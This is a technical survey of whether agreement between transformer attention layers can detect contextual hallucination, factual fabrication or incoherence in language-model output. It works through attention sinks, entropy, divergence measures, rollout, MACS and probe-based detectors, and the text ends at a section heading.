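# Attention coherence across layers as a detector of incoherent or fabricated text in transformer models

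## Attention maps, layers and three kinds of bad output

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of text fragments, called tokens, and predicts the next one. Nearly all large language models are transformers. They sometimes produce fluent text that is false, unsupported by their source material, or self-contradictory. One place to look for signs of these errors is attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another. A large model contains hundreds or thousands of attention heads. For any text, each head produces an attention map, a table of weights that records how much each token draws on itself and on the tokens before it.

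Several research groups have tried to separate good output from bad using a coherence statistic, which is any number that summarises how orderly or consistent attention maps are. Some coherence statistics describe one layer at a time. Others measure cross-layer agreement, meaning how similar the maps of different layers are for the same token. The intuition is that if the layers keep drawing on the same evidence, the output is probably sound, and if attention scatters or shifts from layer to layer, something may have gone wrong. Whether this intuition is correct depends a good deal on what an attention map records.

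### One attention head, step by step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the form of attention that most later models share. The network holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. A head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much token $i$ should draw on token $j$, the head takes the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key and divides it by the square root of the vectors' length $d$. A function called softmax then exponentiates each of token $i$'s scores and divides by their total:

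$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1 for each token $i$. The head uses them to mix the value vectors: $r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$.

The condition $m \le i$ in the sum is the causal mask. A model that generates text from left to right cannot use tokens that do not exist yet, so the mask sets the score for every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. The attention map of one head in one layer is the matrix of these weights, with one row per token. Every entry above the diagonal is zero, and every row sums to 1. The first row is a 1 followed by zeros because the first token can attend only to itself.

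An attention map can misrank how much tokens contribute to the output, because it shows the attention weights but not the value vectors they multiply. Suppose the third token of a text has scores of 2, 0 and 1 for the first, second and third tokens. Softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the value vectors are (0.1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first token receives two thirds of the attention but contributes a vector of length 0.07, while the third token receives a quarter and contributes one of length 0.49, about seven times as much.

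*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point in general terms: which tokens a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves. The paper also describes what happens next. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. The head multiplies its mix $r_i$ by another learned matrix and adds the result to that vector. All heads in a layer do this in parallel, and their contributions add up. A feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then processes each token's vector separately and adds its result. The next layer repeats these steps on the updated vectors with different matrices.

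Attention is the only part of a transformer that mixes information between tokens, as *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) points out. This is probably the best reason to examine attention maps. If a name from an earlier sentence turns up in the wrong place, some attention head carried it there. But the MLP can change a token's vector a great deal without changing the attention maps of its own layer, and a false fact that the MLP supplies need not have come from another token.

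A summary number is appealing because attention maps contain so much data. The larger of the two open models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so it produces 2,304 attention maps for every text. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a single map without further restrictions holds about half a million weights. This model is also an exception to the rule above that attention weights sum to 1. Each head has a learned extra term in the denominator of the softmax, which lets it attend to no token at all, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than 1.

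### Attention sinks

Attention maps from ordinary language models usually show a bright vertical stripe at the left edge, because most heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They argue that because softmax weights must sum to 1, a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and that the first tokens are convenient because every later token can attend to them.

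They tested whether the meaning of those tokens mattered. When Meta's Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, which shows that their position mattered and their content hardly did.

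Sinks are very common. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. On ordinary text, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B Base met this threshold. They also found that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, as in the example above. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of all attention in Llama 405B goes to the first token for a typical prompt. They argue that this pattern is useful because it limits how much tokens blend into one another across many layers. For example, one head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B concentrates its weight on the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it puts its weight on the first token, whose small value vector means that the head changes almost nothing.

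There is some dispute about how much information sinks carry. *BOS Summary* (2026), in a survey of work on models that read images as well as text, mentions a recent argument that the sink holds structured, global information and shapes the output. On either view, sinks are a problem for a coherence statistic. Two layers whose heads all concentrate their attention on the first token agree almost perfectly, and if those heads are idle, the agreement carries no information about the text. When Gu and colleagues fed LLaMA3-8B Base random tokens, 91% of its heads still had a sink, so the most visible regularity in an attention map can persist even when the input is gibberish.

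### Three kinds of bad output

Researchers use "hallucination" for many kinds of failure. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) defines hallucinations as fluent outputs that are factually incorrect or that the input does not support. An earlier paper from the same university, *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), quotes a definition that covers nonsensical content and content unfaithful to a source, then labels every incorrect answer to a quiz-style question a hallucination. These definitions are too broad for a question about coherence, because a detector could be detecting at least three different things.

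Contextual hallucination is output that the supplied source does not support. For example, a memo reads "The board meets in Leeds on 4 May", but the model's summary puts the meeting in London. When the source is an image, a caption that mentions a dog where there is none is also a contextual hallucination.

Factual fabrication is output that is false about the world, whether or not the model was given a source. For example, a model is asked who designed the Sydney Opera House and answers that the Norwegian architect Erik Solberg did, after winning a competition in 1957. The architect was Jørn Utzon, a Dane, and the model invented Solberg.

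Incoherence is output that contradicts itself or does not hang together: "Marta has no siblings. Her younger brother drove her to the station."

Each of these can occur without the others. The answer about Erik Solberg is coherent, and a model could add a birthplace and a list of his other buildings without introducing an inconsistency. A contradiction can consist entirely of supported sentences. Suppose a police file holds two witness statements, one saying that the shop was shut at nine and the other that it was open. A summary that asserts both without attributing them contradicts itself, although the file supports each sentence. And if the source is an old newspaper article that names a former mayor, a model that substitutes the current mayor produces a contextual hallucination that happens to be true.

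A detector that separates right from wrong quiz answers has shown some skill at detecting factual fabrication. It may still be unable to detect contradictions, which its test set may not have contained.

### The claim and its three links

The claim under examination is that scattered or inconsistent attention signals internal contradiction, and thereby bad output. Versions of it are current in the literature. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes faithful reading of an image as spatially coherent and says that hallucination-prone states often show "fragmented" attention, by which it means weights that jump sharply between neighbouring patches of the picture. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) makes a similar claim about disagreement between heads. Binkowski and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on sinks, suggest that hallucinations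 may stem from "breakdowns" in the flow of information inside the model. None of these is quite a statement about agreement between layers, but they share a chain of reasoning, and it has three links:

1. The statistic measures something that deserves the name coherence.
2. Low coherence in this sense accompanies a contradiction inside the model.
3. A contradiction inside the model accompanies bad output.

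Attention sinks already make it harder to infer coherence from an attention statistic, and so do the model's architecture and the prompt. In gpt-oss, every other layer restricts its heads to a window of 128 tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds that sink strength in this family alternates between layers, and suggests that the windows are the cause, because in a long text a short window makes it hard for a head to attend to the first token. Neighbouring layers would then differ because of the architecture. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, recorded the first layer at which at least half the heads put an average weight above 0.3 on the first token. In Qwen3, this was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40 others. A comparison between layers 3 and 7 could reflect this difference between prompts whether or not the model went on to answer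 correctly.

A claim that the model contains a contradiction, for instance that some layers push towards "Leeds" and others towards "London", needs separate evidence. A researcher would have to show the two competing answers in the model's internal vectors, or show that changing one of them changes the output. It would be circular to infer the contradiction from scattered attention and then cite scattered attention as a sign of contradiction.

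Even a real internal conflict might not predict bad output very well. A model may represent two competing candidates and still output the right one. It may also have learned a common misconception so thoroughly in training that nothing in it favors another answer, in which case it should produce the false answer without conflict.

An attention statistic can predict errors even if every step in the argument for it is false. For example, hard questions may lead to both more errors and longer answers, and longer answers may produce different-looking attention maps. Such a detector could still be useful to an engineer, but it would not support the claim about contradiction.

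### Probes, AUROC, polarity and forced scoring

Researchers usually test whether attention maps carry a signal by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label such as "hallucinated" from quantities inside the model. The probe is most often a logistic regression, which multiplies each quantity by a learned coefficient, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers train the probe on some labelled outputs and test it on others.

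They generally report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad output a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two good outputs score 0.2 and 0.5, and two bad ones score 0.4 and 0.9. The bad output scores higher in three of the four possible bad-good pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Published values for attention-based detectors cover most of that range. Binkowski and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, report figures from 0.49 for an untrained score to 0.89 for their best probe.

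AUROC alone does not determine how many alarms will be false. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.88 might catch 80% of bad outputs while wrongly flagging 20% of good ones. If one output in fifty is bad, that detector would raise roughly twelve false alarms for every true one.

Polarity is which end of a statistic's scale indicates bad output. Reversing the scores in the example above changes the AUROC to 0.25, so a value well below 0.5 means that the statistic is informative but is being read in the wrong direction. For attention, the correct direction is far from settled. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* reports that attention entropy, a measure of how evenly one row of an attention map is spread, is consistently higher for hallucinated words in image descriptions. But *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) suggests that low entropy may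 also be a bad sign, because the model may have concentrated too much on a few tokens. Consistency has no obvious direction either. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) compared the attention behind pairs of objects in the same caption and found it more similar for hallucinated pairs than for real ones, apparently because diffuse attention looks much the same each time.

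A probe hides this problem because it learns a separate sign for each input. The probe that Binkowski and colleagues built on attention sinks takes 6,720 inputs from one small Llama model, and these signs can differ. Its success would show that the maps contain information about the label. To show that low coherence indicates bad output, researchers need a statistic whose direction they fixed beforehand.

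It also matters whether the model wrote the text it was processing. In both of their papers, Binkowski and his co-authors used maps from answers the model had generated. In the alternative, forced scoring, the experimenter feeds the model ready-made answers, perhaps one correct and one false answer to the same question, and records the maps for each. This takes little effort, and the labels come with the data. If a ready-made answer is word for word what the model wrote earlier after the same prompt, the two procedures give the same maps apart from rounding, because under the causal mask each row depends only on the tokens up to that point. If someone else wrote the answer, the maps show how the model processes an error that it might never have made, and odd phrasing in the false answers could disturb attention as much as their falsehood does.

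## How agreement between layers is turned into a number

No statistic called "attention coherence" appears to have become standard, and papers use the term differently. *When Looking Is Not Enough* uses it for smoothness over an image, which can be checked one layer at a time. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, it means that the model stays consistent with what it has already written without repeating it. The closest thing to a named score for agreement between layers is the Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS), which was designed for another purpose. Researchers who want to measure this agreement therefore have to build a statistic from general-purpose parts, and some of their choices can reverse the result.

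### Statistics that never compare two layers

The simplest part is attention entropy. For one row $p$ of an attention map, with weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j .$$

Entropy is zero when all the weight falls on one token, and its maximum is $\ln n$ nats, when all $n$ tokens get the same weight. *What are Models Thinking about?* computes entropy for each head in each layer and uses the results as features for studying hallucination. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) averages it over all layers, heads and tokens, because a value near zero indicates a sink even when the sink is not the first token.

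Both are pooled statistics, meaning the researcher computes a number for each head or layer and then collects or averages the numbers without comparing layers. Statistics that treat each attention map as a graph, such as the graph's conductance or the eigenvalues of its Laplacian matrix, are also pooled. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) likewise computes divergence for each head separately, not between layers.

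Entropy does not depend on which tokens receive the weight. If a layer's attention shifts from "Leeds" to "London" but is spread just as widely, its entropy stays the same. Averaging entropy over forty layers therefore cannot show that two of them attend to different tokens.

A slightly more ambitious statistic is the spread of a per-layer quantity across layers. If $g_l$ is the average entropy in layer $l$, and $\bar g$ is the mean over all $L$ layers, the spread is the standard deviation

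$$s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{L}\sum_l (g_l - \bar g)^2}.$$

*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) takes a closely related approach, plotting per-layer averages of entropy and other attention features against depth for hallucinated and non-hallucinated responses. Entropy separated the two most clearly in LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, while Phi and Qwen models showed no noticeable change. Comparing entropy uses several layers, but it measures only how widely each one spreads its attention, not which tokens it attends to, so two layers with equal entropy may focus on entirely different tokens.

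### Comparing the rows of two layers

To find out whether two layers attend to the same tokens, a researcher has to compare their rows directly. Let $p$ and $q$ be the rows for the same token in two layers. Cosine similarity treats them as arrows and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{\sum_j p_j q_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}} .$$

The cosine similarity of two attention rows is 1 when the rows are identical and 0 when they attend to no token in common. Because it multiplies weights together, the few largest weights dominate it.

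Spearman's rank correlation discards the sizes. It replaces each weight with its rank within the row and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks:

$$\rho(p,q) = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(R_p, R_q)}{\sigma(R_p)\,\sigma(R_q)} .$$

Rank correlation ranges from −1 to 1. In an attention row of a thousand tokens, most tokens have almost no weight, so two layers can rank the important tokens identically and still have a mediocre correlation because they order the negligible ones differently.

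Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the rows as probability distributions. It averages them into a midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$ and measures how much more spread out the midpoint is than the originals:

$$JS(p,q) = H(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical attention rows and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, for rows with no token in common. Some papers use logarithms to base 2, so the maximum is 1. Its use to track shifts of attention predates most large language models. *Learning Dynamics of Attention* (2019) applied it to successive steps of a reasoning network to measure how far attention moved. In one example, attention peaked on a sequence of four words in one network and nine in another.

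If two layers give the most weight to the same tokens, the second can save computation by reusing the first one's selection. *Kascade* (Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by taking the $k$ tokens with the most weight in layer $a$, adding up the weight that layer $b$ gives them, and dividing by the weight that layer $b$ gives its own top $k$. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with $k = 256$ and texts averaging about 2,300 tokens, most pairs of nearby layers scored above 0.98. The score generally fell as the layers got further apart.

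An agreement score such as 0.98 depends heavily on what the researcher counts. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports two measures for a 28-layer model from the Chinese company Meituan. Adjacent layers had only 57.4% of their selected tokens in common, yet one layer's selection still captured 93.2% of the next layer's attention, because the tokens on which the layers differed carried little weight. The first few tokens and the most recent thousand or so took about 83% of all attention, so much of the agreement may reflect a pattern common to all layers, whatever the text is about.

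### One token, three layers

Suppose a text has four tokens, and three layers give the last of them these rows:

- layer 1: (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)
- layer 2: (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1)
- layer 3: (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1)

Each layer gives one token clearly more attention than the others, and that token is different in every layer. The table compares this case with two others. In the second, all three layers spread their attention evenly, with rows of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). In the third, all three have the row (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

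| Statistic | Three different favourites | Three even rows | One shared favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each row (maximum 1.39 nats) | 0.94 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| Spread of entropy across layers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine between any two layers | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank correlation between any two layers | −0.33 | undefined | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence between any two layers (nats) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

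Entropy and agreement give opposite results on the first two cases. If scattered attention over tokens is the warning sign, the even rows look bad and the three different favourites look fine. If disagreement between layers is the warning sign, the three different favourites look bad and the even rows get a perfect score, although they select nothing. Entropy is the same for the first and third cases, and cosine similarity is the same for the second and third. The spread of entropy is the same in all three cases. Rank correlation cannot be calculated for even rows because there is no order to compare.

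Averaging the three layers before measuring entropy gives yet another result. When each layer favours a different token, the average is (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), with an entropy of 1.31 nats, close to the maximum. Attention therefore looks diffuse even though every layer was concentrated. "Fragmented attention" could mean either diffuse attention within layers or concentrated layers that disagree, so the term is ambiguous unless a paper specifies whether it averages before or after measuring.

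### Attention rollout and MACS

Another approach merges all the layers into one map. The best-known method is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They proposed it because, by the higher layers, a token's vector already contains information from many other tokens, so a weight on token 5 in layer 20 need not mean the model is drawing on the word at position 5.

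Rollout averages the heads in each layer, then averages the result with an identity matrix: $\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5A^{(l)} + 0.5I$. The identity matrix represents the part of a token's own vector that the residual stream carries forward. Rollout then multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first. Each entry in the product sums the weights of all the routes by which information could have travelled from one token to another. Suppose token C attends to token B with a weight of 0.6 in layer 2, and token B attends to token A with a weight of 0.5 in layer 1. Averaging with the identity matrix halves both weights, so this route from A to C contributes 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075.

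Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared these changes with the attention scores. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment model, where they used gradients to judge importance, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.13. Their models all let tokens attend in both directions, and they warned that rollout would be biased towards the first tokens in a left-to-right model. In *Attention-based attribution* (2025), a research post from the AI infrastructure company Baseten, O'Neill, Liu and colleagues found that rollout converged on a small set of input passages with little variety.

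Rollout combines layers without measuring whether they agree. MACS comes closer to doing that. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, designed it to explain which input tokens matter to an output, not to detect errors. For each token that the model generates, the calculation has four steps:

1. In each head, take the attention that goes to previously generated tokens and spread it evenly over the input tokens.
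2. In each layer $l$, find the strongest weight $a$ that any head $h$ puts on input token $i$.
3. Multiply this weight by 0.8 and add 0.2, so that one layer that ignores the token cannot reduce its score to nearly nothing.
4. Multiply the results across all layers.

$$C_i = \prod_l \left(0.8\,\max_h a_{l,h,i} + 0.2\right)$$

If each layer in the three-layer example has one head and all four tokens belong to the input, a token that gets the most attention in all three layers scores 0.76³ = 0.44. If a different token gets the most attention in each layer, those three tokens score 0.06 each, as does every token when attention is spread evenly. MACS gives a token a high score only if attention to it is both strong and persistent across layers, which is perhaps what people mean by coherent attention. However, it barely distinguishes layers that focus on different tokens from layers that spread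 their attention evenly.

Lan and colleagues tested MACS on 350 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, choosing questions whose answers appeared in the supplied passage. Llama 3.1-8B answered them, and the researchers checked how highly MACS ranked the tokens of the correct answer within the passage. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every answer token ranks above every other token. MACS scored 0.601, against 0.147 for rollout and 0.113 for random scores. AttnLRP, a more computationally demanding method that traces relevance backwards through the network, scored 0.565.

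They also hid tokens from the model to see whether the highly ranked ones affected its output more than the others, and MACS did about as well as AttnLRP. The score fell to 0.570 when they used the mean over heads instead of the strongest head, and to 0.443 when they used the weakest head.

These results support MACS as an explanation tool, but they don't show whether it can detect errors, because the experiment never compared correct answers with incorrect ones. Lan and colleagues also scored MACS generously, using for each question the generation step at which it located the answer best. Identifying that step requires already knowing the answer. In 97.68% of cases, that step came before the model began to write the answer, so MACS does seem to pick up something about how the model retrieves information.

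MACS produces one score per input token for every generated token, so using it as a detector would require a way to reduce these scores to a single number. The published version also converts the scores at each step to z-scores, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 however well the layers agree. This helps rank tokens but removes the overall level of agreement, which a detector would probably need. The raw products keep that level, but they shrink with each additional layer, so a threshold set for a 32-layer model would not work for an 80-layer one.

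### Which heads to compare

The example above gave each layer a single row, but a real layer has dozens of heads, each with its own row. Head 3 of layer 5 has no obvious head in layer 6 to be compared with, because a head's number is only its storage position. As Deshmukh and colleagues point out, nothing in the architecture requires head $i$ of one layer to resemble head $i$ of another.

There are three common ways to compare attention heads across layers: average the heads in each layer first, pair heads by number, or pair each head with the most similar one in the other layer. Mu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models*, tried all three on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using 100 samples from each of two question sets, and the measured agreement depended on the method. With averaged heads, most pairs of layers had a Jensen-Shannon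 divergence of around 0.05 (lower means closer agreement). When they paired heads by number in adjacent layers, the mean rose to about 0.2, roughly what random pairing gave. Pairing each head with its best match brought it below 0.1 in most layers.

Some of this gap is mathematically unavoidable, because averaging heads first can never give a higher Jensen-Shannon divergence than the mean over any one-to-one pairing of heads. Suppose layer 5 has one head that favours token A and one that favours token B, and layer 6 has the same two heads in the opposite order. Pairing heads by number gives a large divergence, while averaging them gives zero. Averaging also discards information. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, found that averaging heads within each layer consistently made hallucination detection worse.

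Best-match pairing seems the most defensible option. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) gives a formula for it, which takes each head's highest similarity to any head in the other layer and averages these values over heads. Deshmukh and colleagues found in their experiments that reusing token selections between matched heads was consistently more robust than using one selection for the whole layer, and that pairing heads by number was worst.

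But best-match pairing is biased toward high scores. With 32 candidates, at least one will usually resemble a given head, so a researcher needs to know how high the score would be by chance. Pairing the heads anew for each text may also hide the change the researcher is looking for. A fixed pairing avoids this. For example, *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) matches heads by comparing their learned query and key matrices, which are the same for every text.

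The same question arises for tokens. An answer of 200 tokens may contain one invented name, and an average over all 200 could easily hide it. O'Neill and colleagues compared attention patterns between models, and took the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence and the smallest rank correlation over all rows to find the worst case. Deshmukh and colleagues also used the minimum over tokens when choosing which layers could share selections. A minimum is more sensitive than an average to a single error, but also to a single odd token unrelated to any error.

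### Keeping or dropping the sink

Attention sinks can change the result even more. If a sink in front of the text receives 80% of the attention in both layers 1 and 2 of the example, and the remaining 20% divides as before, the rows become (0.8, 0.14, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) and (0.8, 0.02, 0.14, 0.02, 0.02). Their cosine similarity rises from 0.31 to 0.98. Dropping the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 brings it back to 0.31.

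The sink can also make layers that agree on the other tokens appear to disagree. If one layer puts 90% of its attention on the sink and another puts 50% there, and both divide the rest in the same proportions as layer 1, their cosine similarity is 0.86 with the sink included and exactly 1 without it.

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, argue that cosine similarity, Jensen-Shannon divergence and entropy all mix two questions: how much attention the sink takes, and how the other tokens divide the rest. For entropy the separation is simple. If the sink receives a share $s$, and $c$ is the rescaled row without it, then

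$$H(p) = H(s, 1-s) + (1-s)\,H(c).$$

In the example with the 80% sink, the entropy of 0.69 nats consists of 0.50 from the split between sink and text and 0.19 from the text itself. Papamichalis and Ruane applied this separation to the fall in attention entropy during training. Growth of the sink explained 30% of the fall in a model with 70 million parameters, 95% in one with 1 billion and 79% in one with 1.4 billion. Most of the fall in the two larger models was therefore not a sign of sharper attention. They also report that researchers rarely disclose whether they kept the sink.

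Removing attention sinks could also remove useful signal, because Binkowski and colleagues show that earlier attention-based detectors implicitly depend on them. Researchers also define sinks differently. Zan and colleagues set aside the first 16 tokens, while O'Neill and colleagues flag any token whose attention, on a logarithmic scale, is more than three standard deviations above the mean, which mostly catches punctuation and articles. It is probably safest to report the statistic both with and without sinks.

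### Why layers in a working model disagree

Layers may need to disagree to process text well, which limits even a perfectly computed agreement score. In the rollout example, information passed from A to C because B attended to A in one layer and C attended to B in the next. If C had attended to B in both layers and B had never attended to A, the attention maps would have agreed more, but the information from A would not have reached C.

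Layers in working models do differ in this way. Rajabzadeh, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *EchoAtt*, compared the attention of every pair of layers in several models, using film reviews cut to 512 tokens. Attention was similar across the inner layers but different in the first and last few. In LLaMA2-13B, the outliers were the first four layers and the last one. O'Neill and colleagues describe early layers as mainly processing grammar and later ones as mainly processing meaning. In their blind comparisons, doctors judged which layers best showed where a passage in a clinical note came from, and preferred those from about halfway up to just before the end. This result reflects what looks sensible to people, but it suggests that averaging over all layers combines layers that do different jobs.

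Mu and colleagues made layers agree by copying attention weights from one layer into others without rearranging the heads. When 17 of LLaMA3-8B's 32 layers used copied weights, the model kept only about half of its average benchmark performance. Copying into only the 10 least sensitive layers preserved 90% of average performance, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 52% to 26%. A version that aligned the heads and corrected the remaining differences kept 97% with 17 layers, so mismatched heads account for some of the damage. The corrections also helped, and the researchers conclude that small differences between layers carry features the early layers depend on. Deep layers were far less sensitive to changes, which fits the finding by Deshmukh and colleagues that attention in deep layers changes a token's vector less. Disagreement between two late layers may therefore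 matter little even when it is large.

Two layers can attend to the same word but take different information from it, so agreement between their attention weights doesn't guarantee that they work together either. Mu and colleagues found that adjacent layers were most similar in their attention weights, and less similar after each layer multiplied its weights by its value vectors.

A raw agreement score is therefore hard to interpret. A Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.25 nats might be normal between layers 1 and 2 of a model but unusually high between layers 15 and 16. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023), which compares attention between models, notes that a divergence is high or low only relative to a reference value, and uses the divergence between two nearly identical models as that reference. For a detector, the natural equivalent would be the usual divergence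 between the same two layers on sound text of similar length.

Similarity between layers may depend too little on the text to provide a useful signal. Mu and colleagues found that the pattern depended largely on the model. In LLaMA3-8B, layers 5 and 6 were always alike, and the first layer always differed from the rest, on both question sets. They found more similarity on the easier set, but its prompts were also much shorter. Averages over 100 samples could also hide the variation between individual texts that a detector would rely on entirely.

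## Experiments with classifiers trained on attention statistics

Most attention-based detectors never compare layers, so they do not need an estimate of how much two layers normally disagree. They feed pooled attention statistics to a probe, which learns what is normal for each head. These detectors work fairly well, so the claim about coherence depends partly on whether agreement between layers contributes to their success.

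### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues designed Lookback Lens (2024) to detect contextual hallucination. The idea is that a model that departs from its source attends less to the prompt, which contains the source, and more to its own recent words. For the token at position $i$, let $P_i$ be the average weight that a head puts on a prompt token, and $R_i$ the average weight it puts on an earlier token of the answer. The lookback ratio is

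$$\ell_i = \frac{P_i}{P_i + R_i}.$$

Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and receives 0.5 of a head's attention, while the ten answer tokens generated so far receive 0.3. The average attention per token is then $P_i = 0.005$ for the prompt and $R_i = 0.03$ for the answer, and the ratio $P_i/(P_i + R_i)$ is 0.14. If the prompt's share rises to 0.7 and the answer's share falls to 0.1, the ratio rises to 0.41. Lookback Lens computes this ratio for every head and feeds the ratios to a logistic regression. Llama-2-7B-chat has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the regression gets 1,024 inputs per token.

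The original test may have overstated the method's accuracy. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, point out that its random split could put passages from the same response into both the training and the test data. They repeated the test on the same Llama-2-7B-chat outputs but kept each response entirely in one set or the other. With a better-tuned probe, the AUROC for single tokens was 0.72 on questions about a document and 0.74 on news summaries, compared with 0.50 and 0.54 for the model's own next-token probabilities. The ratios therefore contain information about unsupported text that those probabilities do not.

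There is some evidence that the ratio works better for contextual hallucination than for factual fabrication. *What are Models Thinking about?* reports higher and steadier ratios for sound summaries of news articles than for hallucinated ones, but overlapping curves on HaluEval, which it uses for factual errors. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the paper's formula does not separate the prompt from the answer. It divides a token's attention to all earlier tokens by all of its attention, which under a causal mask equals 1 minus the token's attention to itself.

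### Distance from even attention

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026), Gijs van Dijk measures how far each attention row is from perfectly even. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for an even reference row over $T$ tokens reduces to

$$D(p) = \ln T - H(p).$$

This divergence is the logarithm of the number of tokens minus the attention entropy. The row (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.94 nats out of a possible 1.39, so its divergence is 0.45. A row with equal weights has a divergence of zero. Van Dijk averages the divergence over the answer's tokens for each head and trains a logistic regression on these averages with a lasso penalty, which pushes most of the coefficients to exactly zero.

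On three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was about 0.84 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it ranged from 0.77 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.95 for Qwen3-4B. It was around 0.90 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, but the models answered those questions in multiple-choice form, with a single letter. Van Dijk compares this with 0.83 for an earlier detector, which other researchers had tested on free-form answers, so the two numbers come from different tasks. The TriviaQA results for Llama and Mistral match to the third decimal place on all three metrics, which could be a copying error.

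The direction of the signal is less clear than its strength. The paper suggests that reliable knowledge goes with concentrated attention, but also that hallucinations arise when attention concentrates on misleading tokens. Among the most extreme tokens, wrong answers had more concentrated attention than correct ones. *What are Models Thinking about?* found that hallucinated text had higher entropy on average, meaning less concentrated attention, on both of its datasets, though only slightly on the news summaries. Both findings can be true, since one concerns extremes and the other averages, but together they do not give an engineer a rule for detecting wrong answers. Van Dijk concedes that the signal does not reduce to "high divergence in this head means a wrong answer".

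The paper also locates the signal at factual tokens, because named entities made up 73% of the words in the top 1% of divergence. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because named entities were already 67% of all the words. The sample is also small, since the top 1% of the 1,445 words analyzed is about 15 words, of which 11 were named entities.

### Laplacian eigenvalues are sink scores in disguise

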